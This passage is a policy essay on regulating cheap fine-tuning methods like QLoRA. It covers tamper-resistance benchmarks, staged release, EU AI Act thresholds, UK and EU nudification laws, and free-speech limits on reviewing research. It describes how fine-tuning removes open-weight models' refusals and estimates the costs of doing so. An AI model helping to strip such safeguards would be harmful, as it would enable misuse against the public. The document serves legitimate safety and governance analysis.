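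A newer approach goes further and trains the model against the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. A model with 1 billion parameters needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model's medical knowledge as it did after filtering alone. If the same ratio held for the models in *Deep Ignorance*, an attacker's cost would rise from under $100 to at most about $2,000. This would deter some people, but the cost would still be tiny compared with the budget that OpenAI assumed.

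Other defences are meant to make refusals survive modification, but they have done badly in independent tests. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, put 21 open-weight models, including five versions with published defences, through a standard set of modifications. On a 0-to-1 scale for harmful answers, every model scored above 0.74 after at least one modification while keeping most of its general ability. One defence lowered the worst score somewhat, but the defended model got only about 18% on a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 45% for the original. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, though early tests on two larger ones gave similar results. Hossain and colleagues did not test data filtering.

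Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the job harder. This exposes a weakness in the case for leaving methods alone. A worst-case test can leave out the cost of modification because it measures what a well-funded attacker could do. But when a defence works by raising that cost, a cheaper method takes away some of the protection. A developer who publishes a model because modifying it would cost too much therefore has a reason to care about future methods that, like QLoRA, make modification cheaper.

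### Releasing in stages

Staged release lets a developer learn how people use a model before publishing the weights. A company might first let a small group use the model on its servers, then open it to the general public, then offer hosted fine-tuning, and finally publish the weights. Until that last step, it can watch for misuse, withdraw access, or stop the release.

Thinking Machines describes this as choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each point. Defenders with early access can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same model. Hosted fine-tuning also lets the developer see what customers can do by modifying the model while the developer can still change its plans. If someone invents a better method in the meantime, the developer can try it on the model before publishing anything.

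There is little evidence yet on how well staged release works for powerful open-weight models. Thinking Machines says it has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step or what should stop the process. Casper and colleagues discuss intermediate arrangements, such as keeping part of a model on the developer's server while users run the rest, but these are slow and their security is uncertain. The stages also have to follow one another fairly quickly, because a defender's head start is worth less once other models have caught up.

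### Rules that already leave methods alone

Existing rules mostly take the same approach, though their drafters did not always have modification methods in mind. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to attach a checklist to every paper. On the 2026 version, they report whether they have discussed possible harms to society. A paper that improves the quality of generative models might mention deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos. But a paper on a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks does "not need to mention" that the algorithm could help people train deepfake models faster.

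QLoRA is close to this exempt example because it is a general way to train neural networks with less memory. The checklist also lists "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" as a possible way to mitigate harm. It gives no reason, but one plausible reason is that wider access lets more people study models and build defences. A separate question about safeguards covers scraped datasets and models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models, but does not mention training methods.

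In its broader code of ethics, NeurIPS (2026) asks contributors to consider foreseeable ways their technology could harm people, including through side effects and misuse. An inventor of an enabling method could reasonably discuss its risks there. However, the checklist allows the inventor to omit the most obvious risk, and conferences vary in how closely they examine checklist answers.

European law also regulates models more strictly than open-source tools. Under Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and help needed to comply with the law. Tools that a third party offers to the public under a free and open-source license are exempt, unless the tool is itself a general-purpose AI model. The exemption remains in the July 27, 2026 text on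 the European Commission's *Article 25* page. The Commission's *Recital 89* page explains that developers of such tools should be encouraged to document them but not required to take on legal duties to others in the AI supply chain.

The maintainers of PEFT or bitsandbytes therefore owe nothing under this article to a company that builds their library into a high-risk system. This exemption is weaker support for leaving methods alone than it may seem, because the duty concerns cooperation between businesses, and a supplier could fulfill it without asking whether criminals might use the tool. Exempting open-source tools from a duty to share information doesn't show that lawmakers considered a safety review and rejected it.

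The providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have much heavier duties. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its provider must then evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks. These duties apply even if the model is open source, according to the European Commission's guidance. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply. In the US, an executive order of June 2, 2026 gave agencies until August 1 to adopt a voluntary framework for pre-release review, according to CTC Sentinel (2026).

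### The one-third threshold

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model in the EU could in principle take on a provider's duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, the rule of thumb is whether the modification uses more than one third of the computing that went into the original model. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach that level, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A modifier who does reach it has to document only the modification. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

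An ordinary LoRA run is nowhere near one third. *Deep Ignorance* gives enough figures to work out an example. O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, and some of their later tests used LoRA on 305 million tokens. By the same rule of six operations per parameter per token:

original training = 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

one third of that ≈ 7.6 × 10²¹ operations

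LoRA run = 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

The LoRA run uses about 0.06% of the original computing, or one six-hundredth of the threshold. The true share is somewhat smaller because LoRA skips part of the calculation. Reaching the one-third threshold would require fine-tuning the model on about 183 billion tokens. The run's 305 million tokens is already a lot for fine-tuning, and a run on ten million would be about 18,000 times too small to reach the threshold.

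Most of these models are too small for the rules to cover, since the Commission's guideline for a general-purpose model starts at 10²³ operations. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the Commission's examples took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations. If a modifier does not know and cannot estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure. Freshfields, a law firm, gives this figure as one third of 10²³ operations, or one third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk.

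| Basis for the threshold | One third | Multiple of the 305-million-token LoRA run |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training, 2.3 × 10²² | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 600 |
| Unknown training, general-purpose model, 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² | 2,600 |
| Unknown training, model with systemic risk, 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 260,000 |

A compute threshold measures how much computing a modifier used, which can be a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing than teaching it a new language. The underlying test of significant change could still catch a small but dangerous modification, but only if regulators noticed it. The threshold also applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that anything the original provider later does to its model counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. This makes sense if the original provider has already tested what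 small modifications can do. If it hasn't, their effects may well be untested.

### Methods that improve after the test

The main objection to relying on model tests is that a developer tests a model once, but people can modify it for years afterward with methods that keep improving.

The objection is weak for methods that only cut costs, because OpenAI's imaginary attacker did not need them. It is stronger for methods that get more out of the same weights, such as a better way to train a model on scarce data, or software that helps it plan long tasks. A test cannot include such methods if they are invented after it is run. Casper and colleagues say that simple modifications have sometimes raised a model's abilities well above what its developer advertised, and that nobody understands these gaps well for open-weight models.

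One reply is that developers can leave a safety margin. They can test with more money and skill than real attackers are likely to have, and release the model only if the result falls well short of dangerous. OpenAI did some of this by using its own training software and comparing the result with a model that was below the High threshold.

How wide the margin should be depends on how fast methods improve. Suppose that fine-tuning became more efficient at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimate for AI training in general. After two years, an attacker with $1 million could do what would have cost $36 million at the time of the test. A developer who wanted the test to hold for two years would have to allow for that. This estimate is crude because more computing does not always help. OpenAI's additional cybersecurity training achieved little, and greater efficiency cannot make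 up for a lack of the right data. But the estimate suggests that a margin that looks generous at release could disappear while people are still using the model.

The other reply is that developers can reassess a model when an important new method appears. This works well during a staged release or for a model behind a hosted service. For published weights, it comes too late to prevent anything. Casper and colleagues note that people were downloading gpt-oss over 3 million times a month. Reassessment is still worth doing, because a bad result could alert defenders and lead the developer to hold back its next model, but developers have to rely mainly on the safety margin.

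Margins are hardest to maintain when developers judge a model mainly by its marginal risk. If a new method made every open-weight model equally more dangerous, the next model released would look no worse than its competitors, and its developer could truthfully report that it added little risk. Wallace and colleagues warn of a similar problem, in which a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, gradually reaches a dangerous level. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. That would solve the problem if developers set a fixed limit and kept to it, but outsiders can check this only if they know the limit, and OpenAI would not tell METR what its limit was.

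## The case for restricting only tools built for harm and services that can screen users

A middle position is to regulate tools made for a harmful purpose and companies that can see what their customers are training, while leaving general methods and libraries such as LoRA and PEFT alone. On this view, the harm comes from particular files and training jobs, which the law can target without requiring anyone to predict how people will use a general method. Lawmakers have gone furthest on sexual images, and both the UK and the EU adopted new bans in this area in 2026.

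### The UK offence and adapter files

Making or possessing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse was already a crime in the UK, but possessing a model built to produce them was not. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders further train ordinary image models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the result. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks such material, found one web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

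Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing" for use in creating such images or facilitating their creation, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but in July the official text still listed section 72 as not in force, with no start date. *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (Tang, 2026) gives June 29 as the date the Act took effect, but that date does not apply to section 72.

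An adapter file almost certainly counts, although section 72 never mentions adapters. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which fits a file of trained numbers well. The word "facilitating" seems to answer a defendant who argues that an adapter cannot produce any image without the original model. The bill's explanatory notes, published by UK Parliament, say the aim was to cover "digital models or files" designed for creating abuse images. The opposition MP Harriet Cross likewise reads the offence as covering an AI model, a computer program or a digital file, in a committee hearing transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2025). No court can test this reading until the offence is in force.

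The offence does not cover the original image model or the library used to train the adapter, because nobody made or adapted them for this use. The factsheet says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". People who have such a file have a defence if they did not know, or have cause to suspect, what it was. A website that stores users' files is exempt if its operators did not know what the file was and remove it promptly once they do. The Act also extends an existing ban on manuals for abusing children to guides on creating the images with AI. A general LoRA tutorial is not such a guide, even though an offender could learn from it.

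### Nudification tools in the UK and the EU

Nudification tools turn an ordinary picture of someone into a fake nude. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* criminalises making, adapting or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images. Prosecutors need only show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would conclude that the maker or supplier intended the tool for this use. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the creation of such images of people who had not consented.

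The *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) says that the offence would cover apps, websites, AI models and bots, whether or not the people in the images had consented. The offence targets designers and suppliers, so merely possessing such a tool is not an offence under section 99. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces guidance for police on applying it.

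The EU's ban has applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity made without that person's explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the wording, which forbids anyone to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that generates such material.

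Under the ban that negotiators agreed on in May, companies may not market a system for nudification, or any system without reasonable safety measures against it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The ban also binds deployers, who use a system under their own authority, though the AI Act generally places no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal reasons. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among suitable safeguards.

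| | UK, child abuse images | UK, fake intimate images | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying | Making, adapting, supplying | Marketing, putting into service, using |
| Test | Made or adapted for this use | A reasonable person would think it was for this use | Made for this use, or sold without reasonable safety measures |
| Maximum penalty | 5 years in prison | 3 years in prison | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
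| Status | Not in force in July 2026 | In force since June 29, 2026 | Applies since December 2, 2026 |

The EU ban is broader than the UK offences in one respect, because a company can break it with a general image generator it never meant for abuse. But the ban applies to AI systems, and an adapter file or a training library on its own is probably not a system. Someone who uploads an abusive adapter seems more likely to be liable under UK law than under EU law, while a company that builds an app around the adapter could be liable under both.

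On December 3, one day into the EU's ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the ban, but even when a tool's purpose is this obvious, regulators still have to find its operators and make them stop.

### What companies and hosts can check

A hosted fine-tuning service can check the customer's data before training, test the model after training, and monitor how people use it. OpenAI said in 2023 that it passed customers' training data through its moderation tools, and in 2024 that it also ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored their use. It can monitor use because the models stay on its servers, whereas Tinker's customers can download theirs.

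Each check can miss things. A filter can catch openly abusive text, but a customer might disguise harmful examples in a code or spread them over several accounts. Some harmful data also looks legitimate. A toxicology company and a would-be poisoner could upload many of the same papers, so the service has to judge the customer as well as the file.

Sites that host code and models have tended to decide what to restrict based on its purpose. GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, allows security researchers to post software that attackers could also use, but bans using the site to support ongoing attacks. In 2024 it banned projects designed for making non-consensual intimate images. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models and adapters, went further in May 2025 and banned all models made to depict real people. This rule is easier to apply than one about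 purpose, but it also removes models made for harmless parodies and portraits.

Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a proposal by Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, to require online services to assess the risk of someone using them to create child abuse images. A service outside the existing online safety law that failed to agree on precautions, or to carry them out, could have faced a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The requirement would have applied to services, so it would have covered a company that fine-tunes models for customers, and perhaps a site that hosts adapters, but not the inventors of LoRA.

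When the Lords returned to the idea in March 2026, Lord Clement-Jones argued that providers should have to check their models before releasing them to the public. Another member supported the aim but objected that if companies assess themselves, someone has to set the standard, keep it consistent between large and small companies, and deal with superficial assessments (Westminster Brief, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). The government asked Kidron to withdraw the proposal in favor of its own plan to bring more AI services under the online safety law.

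Testing also carries a legal risk, because a company that checks whether its model can produce child abuse images may commit a crime if the model produces them. Lord Hanson, the minister responsible, told the Lords in November 2025 that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy" (debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament). The Act therefore lets the government authorize particular organizations to test. Kidron objected that this allows companies to test but does not require it.

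### Proving purpose when the library is the same

Suppose two people run the same PEFT script on the same image model, one training it on medical scans and the other on abuse images. Each ends up with a small file of numbers that looks meaningless when opened. Supporters of this view would not restrict the library, because nothing about it differs between the two cases.

Investigators can find the evidence elsewhere, in the training images on the person's computer, the file's name and description, the forum where its maker offered it, and what it produces when they run it. The offences also concern the particular thing that someone made, so a prosecutor never has to decide what PEFT in general is for. This works well for child abuse images because a model trained to produce them has almost no legitimate use.

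Restricting only tools built for harm works less well when a harmful result comes from parts that are harmless separately. One person might publish an adapter that reproduces an actress's face, and another might publish one that improves nude figures. A third person loads both and creates an illegal fake nude of the actress, but the makers of the adapters can each point to an ordinary use. Under the UK's reasonable-person test, the outcome would depend on circumstances such as whether the maker of the face adapter recommended the combination.

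Lord Russell, who backed Kidron's proposal, objected more broadly that models designed mainly to produce abuse images were "the tip of the iceberg" and that all the others were doing the damage. A few weeks earlier, people had used Grok, a general-purpose chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual deepfakes. The EU's requirement of reasonable safety measures is one reply, since it applies to general products too. But it gives up some of the simplicity of this view, because a regulator has to decide which safeguards are reasonable. For an open-weight model, that means deciding whether safeguards are enough if a user can remove them with cheap fine-tuning. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027.

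A tool's purpose is hardest to prove when the tool isn't used to make sexual images. Software that removes refusals from a language model has an obvious function, but some people use it to study how refusals work, and others use it because a model keeps declining harmless questions. A model fine-tuned on virology papers could help a vaccine laboratory or a terrorist. A ban on tools made for terrorism would catch the few people who state that purpose and miss a careful group that describes its adapter as a research assistant.

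Supporters can reply that criminal law routinely handles ambiguous tools. For example, it prohibits carrying a crowbar to a burglary without banning crowbars. This approach protects honest library maintainers, but it mostly applies after someone has made or used the tool. That may be acceptable for fraud, because investigators can learn from early cases. It is much less reassuring for biological weapons, where the first attack could be a catastrophe.

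### Jobs that run at home

Companies cannot screen training that people run on their own hardware. With QLoRA, one consumer graphics card is enough to fine-tune fairly large language models, and image models are usually smaller. An offender who expects a service to refuse can buy a gaming computer and train the model at home. Customers can also rent bare GPUs and run their own software, and the rental company does not normally inspect what they train.

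Screening still matters for models that people cannot easily fine-tune on their own hardware. Some of the strongest models have never had their weights published, so the developer's own service is the only way to fine-tune them. Anyone the service rejects has to use an open-weight model, which is usually some months behind. The largest open-weight models are also hard to fine-tune at home. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 GB even at four bits per weight, which is more than twenty 24 GB gaming cards can hold. Offloading weights to system memory or disk avoids this limit but makes fine-tuning slow.

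Many people also use services rather than train their own models because services are more convenient. Most users of a nudification site want a picture in a few seconds and have no interest in setting up training software. Closing the site could stop many of them, though not a determined hobbyist.

The UK's image offence also applies in the home, because it covers making and possessing a generator wherever it is kept. Police who search a computer for abuse images could also charge its owner over the adapter. But they need a reason to search, and an offender who trains an adapter privately and shares nothing rarely gives them one.

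Under this view, the image offences apply to small models that people can train at home, and screening applies to large models that they cannot. This leaves a gap for open-weight language models that are capable enough to help with fraud or hacking and small enough to fine-tune on a home computer. No company sees that fine-tuning, and neither the image offences nor the EU ban covers the models. Ordinary laws against fraud and hacking still apply once someone commits the crime, but each method that cuts memory use moves more models into this gap.

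## The case that such reviews are pointless or harmful

Some critics oppose reviewing the methods that widen that gap. They argue that review is pointless because a method is a short, general idea that anyone can copy, and harmful because it burdens researchers who have little money and leaves control of AI with large companies. A rule that stopped nobody couldn't concentrate power, so both claims can hold only if honest people comply and everyone else evades the rule, which is roughly what the critics expect.

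### What QLoRA's inventors said about misuse

Dettmers and colleagues discuss the misuse of their own method near the end of the QLoRA paper, calling fine-tuning "a dual-use technology that can be abused to cause harm". They argue that "equalizing access" to language models, which are quickly becoming ubiquitous, will allow better independent analysis than leaving them to corporations that release neither models nor source code. They expect QLoRA to do more good than harm, especially for the researchers with the fewest resources.

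The QLoRA paper's passage on misuse is two sentences long, and its reasoning has gaps. QLoRA only works on a model whose weights the user has, so it doesn't open up the closed models the paper criticizes. The paper compares publishing with leaving everything to large companies, but omits options in between, such as warning developers of open-weight models a few weeks ahead. It also doesn't estimate how much harm cheaper fine-tuning might do. Its safety testing, which it describes as limited, measured social bias. On a test of stereotyped sentences where lower is better, Guanaco scored 43.5, against 66.6 for the original LLaMA.

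It is not obvious what an outside reviewer of QLoRA would have added in May 2023. Meta had released LLaMA without training it to refuse requests, so there were no refusals for QLoRA to remove. Supporters of review can still cite QLoRA as an example of what happens when inventors judge their own work.

### Short ideas and their variants

The claim that review is pointless is strongest for papers. LoRA can be written in one line, and QLoRA adds the instruction to store the base model's weights in four bits. Other groups have since published many variations. The survey *Model Compression and Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) describes several that combine quantization with LoRA, including QA-LoRA, LoftQ and LACos-BLOOM.

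LoftQ shows how small the steps can be. QLoRA's adapter starts at zero, so training begins from a model that contains all the rounding errors of quantization. If Q(W) is the quantized matrix, the error is W − Q(W). LoftQ chooses starting values for the adapter so that

BA ≈ W − Q(W)

and the adapter undoes part of the damage before training begins. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CLoQ*, choose the starting values in another way, by making each layer of the quantized model, adapter included, behave as much like the original layer as possible. They report better results than earlier methods, especially at two bits per weight. A reviewer who held back one of these papers would have left the reader with the others, which do nearly the same job.

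Supporters of review can fairly reply that QA-LoRA builds directly on QLoRA, so it shows that people can easily vary a method they have read about, not that they would have found the original just as soon without the paper. And the people supporters worry about most can't turn an equation into working software. The library matters more to them, and it takes much longer to recreate than a formula.

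### Two arguments against licensing

The best-known versions of both claims date from mid-2023, after a white paper proposed safety standards, and possibly licenses, for developers of the most capable models. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, replied at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which calls the attempt to control AI this way "pointless and ineffective".

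Howard argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can serve almost any purpose, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. The only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model from the public and offer a narrow service instead. But people inside the company would still have the full model, and could fine-tune it, study its weights, and use it to build the next one faster. Everyone who wants to compete would then have a reason to steal the weights, which are easy to copy, or to train their own model, which volunteers could do by pooling their gaming computers. Enforcing the rules would take surveillance of personal computers, and if AI became very powerful, the few with full access could end up stronger than any state.

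Howard would regulate use instead. Someone who does harm with a general tool would be liable, but its maker usually would not. Governments would also secure facilities and equipment that could be used to do harm, such as chemical laboratories and machines that print DNA, and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

These arguments were made about models, but they apply fairly easily to enabling methods. A fine-tuning library is at least as general as a model, and Howard remarks that the basic ideas behind training methods "fit in a few lines of code". The warning about power applies less well, because a few companies would gain a great deal of power by permanently keeping the strongest models to themselves, but very little from a two-month hold on a technique that saves memory.

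Howard also holds that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That is true in a narrow sense, but publication can't be undone, and liability does little to deter an attacker who is willing to die. Howard concedes, too, that an open model can never have the same safety guarantees as a closed one, since anyone can fine-tune it. Supporters of review cite this as a reason to assess risks before release.

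Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on cost. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published by AI as Normal Technology, they argue that malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule and that governments could catch them only by monitoring data centers. Such monitoring gets harder as training gets cheaper. Training Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, took 384 GPUs and 60 days, which they price at under $1 million. They also cite a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019 in the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard. They conclude that licensing would gain "a few years" at most.

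The 44-fold fall over seven years in their figures is about 1.7-fold a year. At that pace, a model that costs 100 times what a group can afford comes within its reach after about eight and a half years. At Ho and colleagues' faster rate for recent AI, it takes about two and a half years, so "a few years" looks roughly right for language models.

The value of a few years depends on what defenders would do with them. MIRI's treaty drafters reason from the same fall in costs that governments should restrict efficient methods too. Kapoor and Narayanan would presumably say this confirms their point about where enforcement leads.

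They also list five harms that licensing would do by leaving only a handful of developers:

- a security flaw in one model would expose thousands of apps at once;
- a job applicant whom one employer's software rejects would meet the same software, and the same rejection, everywhere else;
- a few companies would set the bounds of acceptable speech;
- the same companies' chatbots could shift public opinion on a large scale;
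- they would have more influence over the rules that govern them.

A review of methods would cause these harms only if it kept many people from building or adapting models, so a review that approved nearly everything would not cause them.

### What cheap modification makes possible

Much research on AI safety depends on cheap fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues, who worry about its hazards, give the example of research on the "reversal curse". Lukas Berglund and others fine-tuned models on statements of the form "A is B" and found that the models could not infer "B is A". They needed to fine-tune because only that let them control the order in which each fact was presented to the model.

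Recent studies of safeguards, such as those by Hossain and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues, rely heavily on methods that make models cheaper to modify, because the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them. The evidence for reviewing models instead of methods therefore comes partly from people using the methods. A rule that slowed these researchers down would also delay the discovery that a published defense does not work.

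Cheaper modification could also help volunteers adapt models to neglected languages. Chan and colleagues doubt that a company would make separate versions of its model for hundreds of languages, which leaves the work to volunteers. The QLoRA paper estimates that an iPhone 12 could fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 3 million tokens in a night while charging. At that rate, a volunteer with ten million tokens of text would need four nights, though nobody had tried this on a phone when the paper was written.

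Training at home also keeps data private. A therapist who wants a model to draft notes in a particular style could train it on old notes without sending them to anyone. Dettmers and colleagues expected QLoRA to make such uses possible, because users could own and manage both the data and the model. Any technique that gives the therapist this privacy also gives it to an offender who trains an abusive adapter at home.

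Supporters of review mostly accept these benefits. They reply that a reviewer would approve a method like QLoRA, though the therapist and the volunteer might have to wait a few weeks for it. If so, the two sides disagree about how many methods would face review, how long each review would take, and how often the reviewer would reject one.

### Who would bear the cost

Reviews burden academic researchers more than large companies, because a review takes about the same work whoever submits the method. A large company can easily absorb a month of tests and paperwork, but a doctoral student loses a month of research. Many methods that make models cheaper to modify come from universities. QLoRA did, and CLoQ was developed by mathematicians at the University at Albany and a researcher at IBM.

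Pre-release review would also miss a company that invents a better way to fine-tune and uses it only on its own models. The burden would fall only on those who share their methods, which seems to me the wrong way round even for safety, since outsiders can prepare only for methods they know about.

Supporters can answer the first complaint with the tiered scheme that Ovadya and Whittlestone describe, which would exempt low-risk work. The second is harder to answer, because covering methods that companies use in secret would require inspectors inside the companies, and the scheme would then no longer be a review of publications.

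Drug approval is the usual model for stricter schemes. *An FDA for AI?*, by Carpenter and Ezell, defines approval regulation as a government license that depends at least partly on required experiments, and gives several reasons why a simple version would suit frontier AI badly. It would suit methods such as LoRA even worse. A trial can measure whether a drug works and whom it harms because the drug has a fixed composition and treats a known disease, whereas LoRA has no effect to measure until someone picks a model and some data.

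### The 2026 dispute over open weights

These arguments became a public dispute in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, argued against restrictions. It had 235 signatories by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They include Hugging Face and Unsloth, which maintain fine-tuning libraries. OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

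The letter's signatories defend the freedom to modify models as well as run them. They say businesses, universities and public bodies should be able to adapt a model to their own needs and keep control of their data. They admit that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that more people looking for flaws will find more of them.

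The part closest to enabling methods concerns distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. The signatories call it a widely used technique and want targeted laws against misappropriation "rather than sweeping restrictions on techniques". In a statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed about targeted laws but wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation, because it lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. His proposal targeted particular operations, and neither side asked for a review of distillation, or of any other general method, before publication.

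Amodei said that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models built by startups and universities. He doubted that openness favors defenders. He argued that in biology an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defense would take years even in the best case.

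Critics suspected a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies benefit from rules that keep out competitors. Sacks later compared a regulator for AI to the DMV, the US offices that issue driving licenses and are notorious for their queues. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Many signatories on the other side also had a commercial interest, since they sell chips, cloud computing or services that run open-weight models.

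Techdirt (2026) argued that if tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. The same reasoning would rule out a separate review of LoRA, but it is less convincing for a method that people apply after the test, when nobody is checking the result. Techdirt also worried that the tests could become box-checking that only the largest companies can afford.

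### Compulsory review and free speech

In the US, a law requiring researchers to get permission before publishing a method would face free-speech objections under the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning government bans on speech before publication.

The best-known case about code began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules required a license to share it, and the State Department refused one for both the source code and the paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won, as Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. On appeal, a Ninth Circuit panel agreed that the source code was protected, because cryptographers use code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The panel did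 not extend this ruling to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

Bernstein's victory is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they ruled. The opinion is therefore not binding, though other courts have followed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that it also protects a program that unlocked DVDs, but still upheld an order against distributing the program because the order targeted what it did.

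Rozenshtein argues that weights are different from source code because even an expert can't learn an idea by reading billions of numbers, and people share weights mainly so that a computer can run them. But an article in Lawfare argues that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech, which would subject restrictions on them to the courts' strictest test. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

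The law more clearly favors the critics on methods. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. They expect courts to allow a licensing scheme for models, but a scheme for classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. Scher also led the drafting of MIRI's treaty, so this is a concession from someone who wants to restrict research. The government probably could not show that a paper on storing weights in four bits poses such a threat.

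A compulsory review would be easiest to defend for things that least resemble a paper, such as an adapter file, which is a set of weights, or a hosted fine-tuning service, which does work for customers. A library is harder to classify because programmers read its source code and computers run it. *Corley* suggests that a court might accept a narrow rule aimed at what a particular program does, but such a rule would be difficult to write for a general-purpose library because it does so many things.

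Supporters of review can avoid most First Amendment objections by making review voluntary. The amendment limits the government, so a conference can refuse a paper and a company can hold back its own code without raising a constitutional question. But a researcher whose paper is refused can immediately post it online.

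## Does cheaper modification lead to more harm?

Reviewing methods before release, whether voluntary or compulsory, is worthwhile only if cheaper modification causes harm that would not have happened anyway. Supporters of review think it does, while critics expect people who misuse models to succeed with or without a particular method. The evidence that cheaper modification adds harm is fairly good for fake images of real people but weak for weapons.

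### Marginal risk for models and for methods

Counting the people who misuse a method doesn't show how much harm the method caused, because some of them would have done the same harm another way. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked out how to allow for this when assessing open-weight models. The paper's 25 authors include Kapoor and Narayanan, the Princeton critics of licensing, as well as employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in openness. They borrowed from the way computer-security specialists analyze threats. For each kind of misuse, an assessor works through six steps:

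1. describe the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources;
2. establish how much of this risk exists without open-weight models;
3. list the existing defenses;
4. look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk;
5. judge how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

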